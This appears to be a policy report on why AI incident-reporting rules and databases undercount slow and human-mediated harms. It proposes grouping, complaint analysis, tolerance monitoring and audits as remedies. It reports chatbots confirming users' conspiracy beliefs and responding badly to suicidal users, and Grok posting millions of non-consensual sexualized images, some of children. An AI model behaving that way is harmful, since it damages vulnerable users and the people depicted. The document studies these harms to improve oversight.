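The framework handled the espionage case easily because the event had a clear start and the AI's role was identifiable. It also caught the Grok images and the psychological harm, but presumably only because the fourth criterion let the assessors group many small cases before judging their severity. Judged individually, the images would have scored 2 or 3 on the five-level scale.

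Even with grouping, the result is less certain than it appears in the table. Gomez and colleagues write that both cases escalated at the severity step, which requires Level 4, but also that neither case reached Level 4 in any single category of harm under the scale's written descriptions. They don't reconcile these statements. Both cases scored Level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to combine categories. Apparently the assessors judged the cases severe, and the scale had no suitable entry for distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity.

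One proposed partial repair is to adjust severity ratings for the vulnerability of the people affected. For example, a chatbot that agrees with a strange theory does more damage if the user has psychosis. AI companies already try to predict users' ages and detect signs of mental illness, but no rating of incident severity uses these predictions.

From the ten cases and a reading of current law, Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that lead to under-detection:

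- Rules wait for confirmed harm when the danger is visible earlier. By contrast, countries must notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, however few people are ill.
- Rules assess incidents one at a time and miss what they add up to.
- Some legal thresholds are hard to test in practice. A developer can't easily tell from its data whether it has breached a duty that protects fundamental rights. A figure such as 50 deaths is easy to test, but it leaves out a data breach that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people.
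- Rules require a distinct event when the harm is a standing condition, meaning that it continues across a large population with no clear start, end or single event.

They trace all four to the fact that a trigger requires agreed definitions, which in turn require available data. Where those are missing, rule-writers fall back on the kinds of harm they already know how to define.

The ten cases can illustrate these patterns but can't show how common they are, because Gomez and colleagues chose them to cover the main risk areas in the EU's code of practice. The five escalations therefore don't give a general rate. Gomez and colleagues also tested their own framework and scored the cases themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently. Their criticisms of SB 53 and the AI Act rest on the wording of those laws, which is good evidence about the "single incident"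 rule but weaker evidence about how a regulator would use its discretion.

### What the population figures measure

The best evidence of a standing condition comes from the AI companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The last column of the table assumes 800 million weekly users, in line with the figure for ChatGPT cited in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

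| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Gomez and colleagues give a combined figure of about 500,000 people for "psychosis, mania, or suicidal ideation". That number matches only psychosis and mania, and the suicide figure alone is more than twice as large. Adding the figures for each category would also be wrong, because it would count some users more than once.

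None of these people is an established case of harm from AI. Someone may have been suicidal before opening ChatGPT, and the conversation may have helped. OpenAI points out that distress exists in every society, so any product with enough users will have some who are in distress. The company also expects false positives, which matter a great deal when the condition being measured is rare. Suppose 0.05% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system detects 80% of them but also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else. It would flag about 0.07% of users, and about three in seven of those would be mistakes.

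OpenAI's other main figure is about the chatbot's behavior. The company estimated that a model update had reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the type of conversation. OpenAI has more control over these responses, but a bad response isn't an injury either. Judgments of what counts as a bad response also vary, since the clinicians who rated them agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

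The AI Incident Database (AIID) records all this as one incident, *Incident 1253*, although under its guide a purely statistical pattern would normally be classed as an issue rather than an incident. The record also cites reports of users who were hospitalized or died, so it doesn't rest on the percentages alone. AIID dates the incident October 27, 2025, the day OpenAI published the figures.

Sharma and colleagues, a team of four that included two Anthropic researchers, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a person ends up with false beliefs about reality, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest for disempowerment, from none to severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its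 ratings were within one level of a human's.

They mostly measured potential. A conversation has severe potential for distorting reality if, for example, Claude confirms a user's belief in a government plot. This happened in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In a smaller share, the transcript contained evidence that the potential had become real:

- In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators.
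- In 0.018%, users had done something they came to regret, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted.

These figures come closer to measuring established harm than OpenAI's do, and Sharma and colleagues think they are probably too low, because people don't always return to the chat to describe what went wrong. But a language model inferred the figures from transcripts, and nobody interviewed the users. The study also examined each conversation separately, so its method is poorly suited to detecting the slowest harms. A person whose judgment weakened a little in each of 200 chats might not stand out in any of them.

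Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a different sample for this result, more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. The increase might reflect new models, more vulnerable users, or people becoming more willing to confide in a chatbot. Users also complain less as models make fewer ordinary mistakes, which would make the troubling conversations a larger share of the sample even if their number stayed the same.

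### The Grok images

Harm accumulated much faster in the Grok case, and outsiders could count it. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and the chatbot posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualized images of women.

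The same article reports a broader estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse. The group took a random sample of 20,000 images and found that about 65% were sexualized and that 101 of these showed children. It extrapolated to about three million such images, including more than 23,000 of children. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports the researcher Genevieve Oh's estimate of about 6,700 images an hour over one day. Gomez and colleagues use that number but credit it to the research group AI Forensics. That group's own study, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found that 53% of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire.

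A fake sexual image made without consent already harms the person it depicts, so this evidence shows more than a risk of harm. But the totals don't count victims, since one person can appear in many images. The Center's criteria covered what an image showed, including swimwear, but not whether the person had agreed to it. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) nevertheless describes all three million as non-consensual.

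The databases again disagree about the number of events. In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1329* covers the whole episode with 29 reports, and *Incident 1385* separately covers images of Renée Good, a woman killed in Minneapolis that January, while noting that they are part of the larger case. The OECD has at least two more records, *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* (2026) and *Grok AI Generates Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Prompting Global Backlash and Regulatory Action* (2026). The episode was not a critical safety incident under the state laws, because nobody died and no property was damaged. Three million images would easily meet the European Commission's proposed test of a breach of rights "on a large scale", but it is doubtful whether Grok malfunctioned, because it was doing what its users asked.

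The flood of images on X had a start and receded after X restricted the tool, so it was not an ongoing condition. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by mid-January. But Grok's app and website still produced more explicit images in private, where nobody outside the company could count them.

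Governments didn't need an incident definition to respond to Grok. Several opened investigations within weeks, and an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, questions whether Europe needed new rules or only had to enforce existing ones. That is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to extend incident reporting to every harm, but it is weaker for harms in private chats, where there aren't large numbers of public images to prompt an investigation.

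### Grouping cases by cause

The simplest remedy is to add related cases together before applying the cutoff. Under EU rules, banks already do this with computer failures that share a root cause. Analysts can similarly use MITRE ATT&CK, a reference system for computer security, to connect minor observations that together point to a serious campaign. Gomez and colleagues' fourth criterion applies the same approach to AI incidents.

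Whether accumulating harms are counted depends heavily on the time window and on what counts as the same cause. The 60 deaths from medical advice, like those from the system that causes one death a week, pass a cutoff of more than 50 over a year but not over six months. Suppose engineers trace 35 of the 60 deaths to a faulty update and 25 to an older weakness in long conversations. If "cause" means a specific fault, neither group passes, but if it means the model's tendency to give unsafe medical advice, all 60 deaths count together and pass over a year.

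Gomez and colleagues allow for three types of root cause: technical, capability and contextual. The faulty update would be a technical cause, and the tendency to give unsafe advice would be a capability cause. A regulator would have to decide which type takes priority, because a developer would prefer the narrower grouping. But if the cause is as broad as "people rely on chatbots", the total harm will eventually pass almost any cutoff, and the report won't identify what to fix.

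Grouping would have made the 60 deaths reportable, and it needs few new procedures. But it works only on cases that somebody has already found. A bank knows when its own payment system fails, but when 60 people die after following bad advice, each family may never learn of the other deaths.

### Finding a pattern in individual complaints

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find patterns of harm without investigating each case. People who think a system has harmed them submit reports, and the method checks whether any group files a disproportionate share of them.

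It needs to know each group's share of everyone who used the system. Write this share as μ₀. The regulator picks a factor β for how much over-representation is acceptable, and a probability α for the risk of ever flagging a group wrongly. With k groups, and after t reports, the simplest version of the test flags a group if its number of reports exceeds

t·β·μ₀ + ½·√(2.07·t·ln(k·(2 + log₂ t)² / α))

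The first term is the number of reports the group could file without exceeding the acceptable factor. The second is a margin for chance, which also accounts for the regulator checking many groups and rechecking them after every report.

Suppose the hiring tool that marks down older applicants draws 25% of its complaints from people over 55, who make up 10% of applicants. Suppose also that the regulator tracks 20 groups, with β = 1.5 and α = 0.1. After 100 complaints, the older group has filed 25, short of the roughly 37 needed to flag it. After 1,000, it has filed 250, which exceeds the threshold of about 223, so the test flags the group without requiring proof from any single applicant.

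Older applicants might simply complain more readily. If they are up to 25% more likely than average to report a given harm, Dai and colleagues show that dividing β by 1.25 corrects for the difference. The true risk for the older group is then at least 1.2 times the average. The 25% figure is hard to estimate, particularly after a well-publicized lawsuit has prompted one group to come forward.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. It flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the value of β. In real time, that would have been between late February and late April 2021. But this was a reconstruction, and someone would have had to know to look for myocarditis. The method did less well in an experiment that used real mortgage refusals and simulated complaints. Some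 versions of the test needed thousands of reports, and the most cautious one, under the strictest setting and one pattern of complaints, raised no alarm within 40,000.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) makes the general case for combining complaints in this way. It argues that some individual experiences make sense only alongside others, yet many reporting systems never combine them.

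The method has two weaknesses for chatbots. It finds groups that suffer more than others, so it would miss a chatbot that harms every group at the same rate. It also relies on complaints, and people who think a chatbot has shown them the truth have no reason to complain. Sharma and colleagues found that users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs gave their conversations a thumbs up more often than average. A regulator also could not apply the method to AIID, because it requires first-hand reports about one system with a known population of users, and Dai and colleagues exclude catalogs of that kind.

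### Tolerance monitoring

With tolerance monitoring, nobody has to decide where one incident ends and another begins. A company or regulator tracks the rate of a harm and raises an alarm when it exceeds a set level. Banks watch fraud losses in this way, and the Bank of England requires financial firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. Gomez and colleagues propose three steps for AI:

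1. Agree on categories of harm. OpenAI's signs of psychosis and Anthropic's disempowerment potential overlap but aren't the same, so nobody can compare or combine them.
2. Measure continuously. The companies' published figures are mostly snapshots.
3. Set the levels that trigger a report, such as a sudden jump, a sustained rise or an absolute limit.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a slow harm ever sets off the alarm. Suppose a type of harm occurs 100 times a month, and the alarm goes off at 130, 30% above the baseline. Cases grow by 1% a month. Ignoring random variation, there are 100 × 1.01ⁿ cases in month n, which first exceeds 130 in month 27.

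If the regulator updates the baseline every month to the average of the previous 12 months, the baseline rises along with the harm. Each month's figure is then about 6.6% above the baseline and never gets near 30%.

| Month | Cases | Alarm level, fixed baseline | Alarm level, rolling baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 113 | 130 | 137 |
| 27 | 131 | 130 | 160 |
| 60 | 182 | 130 | 222 |
| 120 | 330 | 130 | 402 |
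| 240 | 1,089 | 130 | 1,328 |

After 20 years there are nearly 11 times as many cases as at the start, and the rolling alarm has never gone off. Steady growth would have to exceed about 4.3% a month, or 66% a year, to trigger it. A rolling baseline is close to useless for a harm that grows slowly, though it is good at catching a burst like Grok's, where the number of images rose about fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next.

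A fixed baseline, however, can trigger an alarm just because the product has more users. If users also increase by 1% a month, the alarm still goes off in month 27 even though the risk to each user hasn't changed. More people are still getting hurt, so a regulator would want both the rate per user, which shows whether the product is getting more dangerous, and the count, which shows how much harm there is.

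The regulator could also keep a running total of cases above the fixed baseline. In the example, this total passes 100 in month 14, more than a year before the monthly alarm. In practice, the regulator would have to subtract a small allowance from the total each month, or chance variation would eventually trigger a false alarm.

### Objections to tolerance monitoring

Psychological harm is always present and always crosses borders, so it permanently meets two of Gomez and colleagues' criteria for escalation. Because a constant alarm would be useless, they propose responding to abnormal change rather than to the presence of harm.

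An alarm based on change, however, treats the starting level of harm as acceptable. In the example, 1,200 people a year come to harm without any alarm because that was the number when measurement began. If the 60 deaths from medical advice came at a steady five a month, this kind of alarm would miss them, just as the "single incident" rule does. An absolute limit, like the one the Bank of England asks firms to set, would catch them. If the harm is already over the limit, the alarm will be permanent, but the company could then be required to publish a plan and regular progress figures instead of filing the same report every month.

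Chance will also produce some false alarms. If cases occur independently at an average of 100 a month, the count will reach 130 in about 0.2% of months. A regulator that watched 500 combinations of company and harm would therefore get roughly one false alarm a month. A few investigators could handle that, and it is far less work than reading a report on every conversation.

Missing baselines are the hardest practical obstacle. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its methods are changing. In the false-positive example, if OpenAI improved its system so that it wrongly flagged 0.02% of users instead of 0.03%, the published rate would fall by a seventh even if no one's health changed. A company could run the old and new methods side by side for a few months and publish both sets of results. Sharma and colleagues have released their prompts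 and rating scales, so other companies could at least measure the same thing.

Nobody can recover a baseline from before chatbots, so monitoring can show whether the problem is getting worse, but not how much of it AI had already caused when monitoring began. Calculating the excess share of cases (one-third in the earlier chatbot example) requires a comparison group, which these figures don't have.

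Privacy is a more serious concern than advocates of monitoring usually admit, because monitoring involves scanning intimate conversations for signs of mental illness. Sharma and colleagues used a tool that summarizes groups of conversations, so researchers can study patterns without reading individual chats. A regulator would need only the rates. But the slowest harms develop over many conversations, and detecting them would require companies to link a person's chats and keep them for longer. Sharma and colleagues could not measure a trend in ordinary conversations because the retention period was short, but short retention also protects users' privacy. Following a small panel of volunteers over several years might be a better way to study long-term effects than keeping everyone's records.

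Finally, the companies hold nearly all the data but, as Gomez and colleagues observe, have the least incentive to report it. Outsiders could count Grok's images, but only while it posted them in public. Without a common rule, each company would also choose its own baseline. Companies that volunteer figures may put themselves at a disadvantage. The AIID recorded OpenAI's disclosure as an incident under OpenAI's name, but its editors would have had nothing to record about a competitor that measured nothing. Requiring all large providers by law to report the same few rates would remove that disadvantage, provided that someone independent could check a sample of the underlying data.

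### Gradual disempowerment

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described gradual disempowerment, a danger that might never produce an incident. As Sharma and colleagues summarize the argument, AI systems become better than people at more and more of the work that keeps an economy and a culture running, and people lose their roles because they can't compete. As people become less central to the economy and culture, they become less able to steer them toward human values, and they may end up with little influence or power.

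No step in this process has to hurt anyone. A company that lets an AI system choose its suppliers may get better prices, and a newspaper that publishes AI-written articles may please its readers. A person makes each decision for a sensible reason, nothing malfunctions, and the loss of influence may take decades to become obvious. An AIID editor would have no specific event to record, and there would be no deaths to count under the state laws. The process best fits the OECD's definition of a hazard, a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm, but all of it would be covered by a single entry.

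Grouping doesn't help, because it adds up small harms and many of these steps aren't harms. Individual complaints wouldn't reveal the pattern either, since most of the people involved would be satisfied. Tolerance monitoring could in principle track, say, the share of loans, hires or news articles that no person has reviewed. But someone would have to decide what level is too high, and that isn't a question about safety data. Sharma and colleagues accept that people can lose a skill or defer to an adviser without being disempowered. Someone who has GPS, for example, is not worse off for losing the ability to navigate by the stars.

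Gradual disempowerment arguably doesn't belong in an incident system, and unemployment is a good precedent for leaving it out. Nobody files an incident report when a factory replaces a worker with a machine. Governments measure unemployment by regularly asking a representative sample the same questions, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A yearly survey of who makes which decisions could serve the same purpose for AI. It would have to begin while people still make most of those decisions, so that later results could be compared with early ones.

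## What incident totals can show

So far, the case that slow and human-mediated harms go uncounted has rested mostly on the wording of rules. The databases now hold thousands of records, so it should be possible to check whether these harms are absent, or are recorded late or under other labels.

### The latest totals

According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), AIID added 148 incident IDs between May and July 2026, reaching Incident 1618. Atherton's earlier roundups list 101 new IDs for August to October 2025, 108 for November to January and 109 for February to April.

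The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is far larger than AIID. It listed about 19,533 entries at the start of December 2026, up from about 17,048 when its newest entry was from September 16. It grew by about 33 entries a day, compared with fewer than two for AIID.

| Source | Total | As of | What one entry is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | IDs up to 1618 | End of July 2026 | An incident that human editors have approved |
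| OECD monitor | About 19,533 | December 1, 2026 | An incident or hazard in the news |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,600 | November 2026 | An AIID incident with extra labels |

The third row isn't an independent count. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT tracker takes its incidents from AIID and uses language models to classify them. AIAAIC's repository would be no easier to compare with the others, since it includes controversies as well as incidents.

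The OECD total includes many events that have hurt nobody. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5,312 of the OECD monitor's 14,530 entries (37%) were hazards in mid-2026. The hazards dated December 1 include a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data center into orbit. Two entries from that day cover the same breach of Canadian government networks.

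AIID's total depends heavily on a small group of people. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. If a few of them search harder, the count rises even if harm doesn't. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases probably draw on largely the same sources, but they don't measure how many incidents appear in both.

### A rising count and a steady share

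Dividing incidents by all AI news is one way to adjust for growing interest in AI. In a presentation at the AAAI conference in January, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of AI-related news events was stable. The monitor's own page, however, states that incidents have "gone down as a share of all AI news". Both statements could be true if they cover different periods.

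Neither finding shows how often AI hurts people. Suppose incidents and AI news events both double in a year, so the share doesn't change. Reported harm per use would have fallen by a third if people used AI three times as much, but risen by a third if they used it only 1.5 times as much. The share can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety, because product launches and stock offerings add to the AI news.

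The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, published in February 2026, divides the monitor's reports into 14 themes. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and others are declining. These trends are useful evidence about what journalists cover, but a theme's share can fall while its cases increase. For example, if discrimination stories rose from 50 out of 500 to 80 out of 1,600, their share would fall from 10% to 5%.

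### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure use directly. They asked in how many conversations about suicide or self-harm a chatbot had encouraged a US user, or failed to discourage them. They compared 2024 with 2025 in three steps:

1. From data on ChatGPT's users and its share of web traffic, they estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
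2. They applied OpenAI's 0.15% figure for weekly users with signs of suicidal planning or intent.
3. They multiplied the result by the share of bad responses, which they put at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that, based on OpenAI's tests.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | Almost 10 times |
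| Individual cases in those OECD entries | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Bad responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

On these estimates, total harm from chatbots grew much more slowly than the six- to tenfold rise in the raw counts, and harm per conversation fell. The third row also shows how much repetition the OECD monitor contains, since only three cases remained from 77 entries after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general stories about the problem.

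The estimates are rough. OpenAI measured its bad responses on deliberately challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. Its 0.15% figure dates from October 2025. Mengesha and colleagues apply it to both years and to every company's chatbots, including companion apps that teenagers use heavily. After allowing for some of this uncertainty, they estimate a 59% chance that use rose while harm per use fell, a 10% chance that both rose, and a 32% chance that the data can't support any classification.

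Calculating the share of incidents that AIID misses requires comparing its recorded incidents with the true number of incidents. The 4 million bad responses are not that number, because an incident requires harm or a near miss and most bad responses probably injure nobody. It would therefore also be wrong to divide 12 incidents by 4 million bad responses and conclude that AIID misses nearly everything.

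### Which harms get in

AIID, a public database, records many human-mediated harms, so its records don't support the claim that it misses them in general. Atherton sorted the 109 incident IDs from February to April 2026 into categories. Scams account for 22, political misinformation and influence campaigns for 16, fake citations and similar failures in formal documents for 10, chatbot interactions for 9, and decisions by police and other institutions for 7. Nearly all of these 64 incidents reached their victims through somebody's decision or reaction. Only 7 of the 109 involved vehicles, robots or medical devices. The state frontier AI laws would exclude nearly all of the 64.

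The same batch has far fewer records of slow harms. The clearest examples are three records about gambling companies that allegedly profiled and exploited vulnerable customers, and one about a user who became dependent on a chatbot "boyfriend". Slow harms may be rare, or they may seldom become the kind of story a contributor submits.

Mengesha and colleagues give a good reason to suspect the second. A harm must pass six filters to enter a database. Someone must detect it, recognize AI's role, make a record of it and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit its scope. Because a harm must pass all six filters, small disadvantages at each one compound. If a sudden harm has an 80% chance of passing each filter, 26% of such harms get in. If a slow harm has a 50% chance each time, fewer than 2% do. These percentages are illustrative,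 since Mengesha and colleagues rank types of harm by their chance of inclusion but don't estimate it.

Records can also arrive years late, even when the harm was quick. Atherton searched news sources in southeastern Europe for incidents that AIID had missed, and added fake medical advertisements from 2024 in Croatia and Bulgaria. The advertisements had been missing because few contributors read the local press.

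Some incidents are recorded late, which makes the most recent year look better than it was. In January 2026, TIME wrote that reports of AI discrimination had fallen in 2025, while those involving malicious actors had grown eightfold since 2022. A scam can be in the news the day after it happens, but a discrimination case may take years to reach court. Some of the apparent fall in discrimination could therefore disappear as lawsuits over decisions made in 2025 come to light.

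Other harms are in the databases but hard to find. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, looked for harms to workers. The OECD monitor had a "workers" label, which returned 600 US incidents from January 2023 to August 2024. AIID had no equivalent, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents with seven keywords, read the matches and judged 57 to be about labor. These included all six incidents that matched "scheduling" but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation".

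The two totals cover different periods and countries, so they don't show which database has better coverage. The "workers" label is also less informative than it looks, because 35% of the incidents with that label were future threats, compared with 25% in the monitor as a whole. Ledford concludes that neither database captures AI's effects on labor adequately. The 57 incidents still support part of the "other labels" explanation, because they were already in AIID and a policymaker would have had to read through the matches by hand to find them.

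### Severity scores

If a database scores each incident by severity, an enormous harm that develops slowly could count for more than an embarrassing deepfake. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* scores each incident from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm.

The scale is based on work by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm requires an observable injury, loss or damage. Intangible harm usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. Paeth and colleagues found it hard to tell whether intangible harm had definitely occurred or only could have. CSET's annotators refined their definitions and examples, which reduced their disagreements but did not eliminate them. At the time, 214 of more than 750 AIID incidents had CSET labels, and Sidhu and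 colleagues report that nobody has applied a single classification scheme to the whole database.

Slow harms can be tangible. A family that repays a debt it never owed has suffered an observable loss, however long the process took. But a gradual loss of trust or privacy is also intangible, so it is hard to record and then hard to score.

Experts reading the same reports often disagree about severity. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers each scored ten incidents for all ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The measure penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 4 counts nine times as much as a 2 against a 3. Agreement was higher on the EU AI Act's risk levels, at 0.56, but that figure is based on only ten ratings and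 could easily change.

Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint severity scores at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. That makes the models a reasonable substitute for one reviewer, but it is an easy standard to meet. For the EU risk levels, the researchers refined the instructions using the same ten incidents they tested on, so the improved result may not hold for new ones. They plan a larger study with separate test cases.

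The tracker's published findings describe parts of the distribution of scores:

- In an earlier version of the data, the MIT AI Risk Initiative found only one incident that scored above negligible for direct environmental damage.
- The number of incidents with moderate or high scores in several categories almost doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

The environmental result probably reflects what counts as an incident. AIID requires a specific event, and a data center's use of water and electricity has no obvious moment of harm. In one entry for December 1, 2026, however, the OECD monitor counts data centers displacing farmland and polluting water across the United States as a single incident. A slow harm can therefore be nearly absent from one database and appear in another as an event with a single date.

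The near-doubling of severe incidents could reflect more use of AI, more reporting, or articles with enough detail for a model to identify several types of harm. It therefore doesn't show that AI became more dangerous per use.

### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two government programs that each harmed large numbers of people over several years are a fairer test of whether databases miss slow harms or only record them late.

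The Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then earn nothing in the second half and correctly claim benefits. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the government would demand money back. A federal judge found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

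In the Dutch case, the tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which benefit claims to examine, and falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Paeth and colleagues note that the scandal led the government to resign.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| System in use | Pilot in 2015, automated at scale from 2016 | Risk-scoring model from 2013 |
| Harm becomes widely known | Around the end of 2016 | 2017 to 2018 |
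| Official reckoning | Government concedes a court case in 2019; royal commission reports in 2023 | Parliamentary inquiry reports in 2020; government resigns in 2021 |
| AIID record | Incident 57 | Incident 101 |

AIID has both cases, which supports the "late, not missed" reading. It had to record them late because it didn't launch publicly until November 2020. Paeth and colleagues cite Incident 101 with the year 2018, which must be the incident's date, since the database didn't exist then. The press made the affair a national scandal around that time, roughly five years after the model came into use. A plot of AIID's incidents by year would therefore show the Dutch harm beginning when the public heard about it.

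The same problem is worse in the OECD monitor. It dates an exposure of South Korean parole records to December 1, 2026, although, according to its own summary, the data had been online for more than a year. This method would probably count Robodebt's court case, settlement and royal commission as separate incidents, and record none for 2015.

Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are two of about 1,600 AIID incidents, and each has the same weight in the total as a single fake video of the footballer Luka Modrić. For harms like these, counting each one only once is a larger distortion than recording them late.

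A strict editor could also label Robodebt automation and leave it out of a count of AI incidents, because its central calculation was simple arithmetic. The preamble to the EU AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The same wrong debts would be easier to count as an AI incident if a machine-learning model had produced them.

These two cases can't show that slow harms eventually get recorded. Both are famous because journalists, courts and parliaments exposed them, so they were almost certain to end up in a database. A benefits system that made the same mistakes in a country with a weaker press might never be recorded, and nobody would know to use it as an example. Publicity also didn't end the harm quickly. Australians were reading about Robodebt by January 2017, but the government kept using income averaging until late 2019.

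### How to measure what is missing

A measurement has to begin with a precise question. Mengesha and colleagues recommend specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For the Dutch case, the question could be, "How many of the families who received childcare benefits did officials wrongly accuse of fraud each year?" The number of families who received benefits is the exposure figure, which allows a fair comparison between years or countries. But it doesn't correct for wrongful accusations that nobody has identified.

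A random audit can estimate how many harmful decisions are missing from public records. Suppose an agency makes 500,000 automated decisions a year, and independent reviewers recheck 1,000 of them at random. If 30 turn out to be wrong and harmful, the error rate is 3%, which implies about 15,000 harmful decisions a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10,000 to 20,000. If public records document 150 of these decisions, about 99% are missing. The audit doesn't depend on complaints or news coverage, and it works just as well for slow harms as for sudden ones. However, it requires access to the agency's files and agreement on what counts as wrong.

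Surveys can do the same for harms that no single organization has on file. Mengesha and colleagues recommend them for harms that are very common or too private to report, such as sexual deepfakes. But respondents can report only harms they know about.

The cheapest method uses the overlap between two lists. Epidemiologists call it capture-recapture. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ cases, and m cases appear on both, the estimated total is:

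N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose AIID has 60 incidents of some type, the OECD monitor has 100, and 30 are in both. The OECD monitor includes half of AIID's incidents, so its 100 are presumably half of the total, which would be 200. The two databases together contain 130, so 70 would be missing from both.

This works only if researchers can match records correctly, the period is fixed, being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other, and every case has a similar chance of being caught. Both AI incident databases rely on the news, so they fail the last two conditions badly. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which 100 make headlines and 900 hardly get noticed. Each database catches 80% of the first group and 1% of the second, so each lists 89, and about 64 are on both lists. The formula gives 89 × 89 / 64, or about 124. Researchers would conclude that the databases had found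 nearly everything, when they had missed about 89% of the incidents.

A useful second list would therefore need a source other than the news, such as complaints to an ombudsman or a tribunal's case files. People appeal against wrong decisions whether or not journalists cover them. In 2017, members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal were already ruling against Robodebt's income averaging in unpublished decisions.
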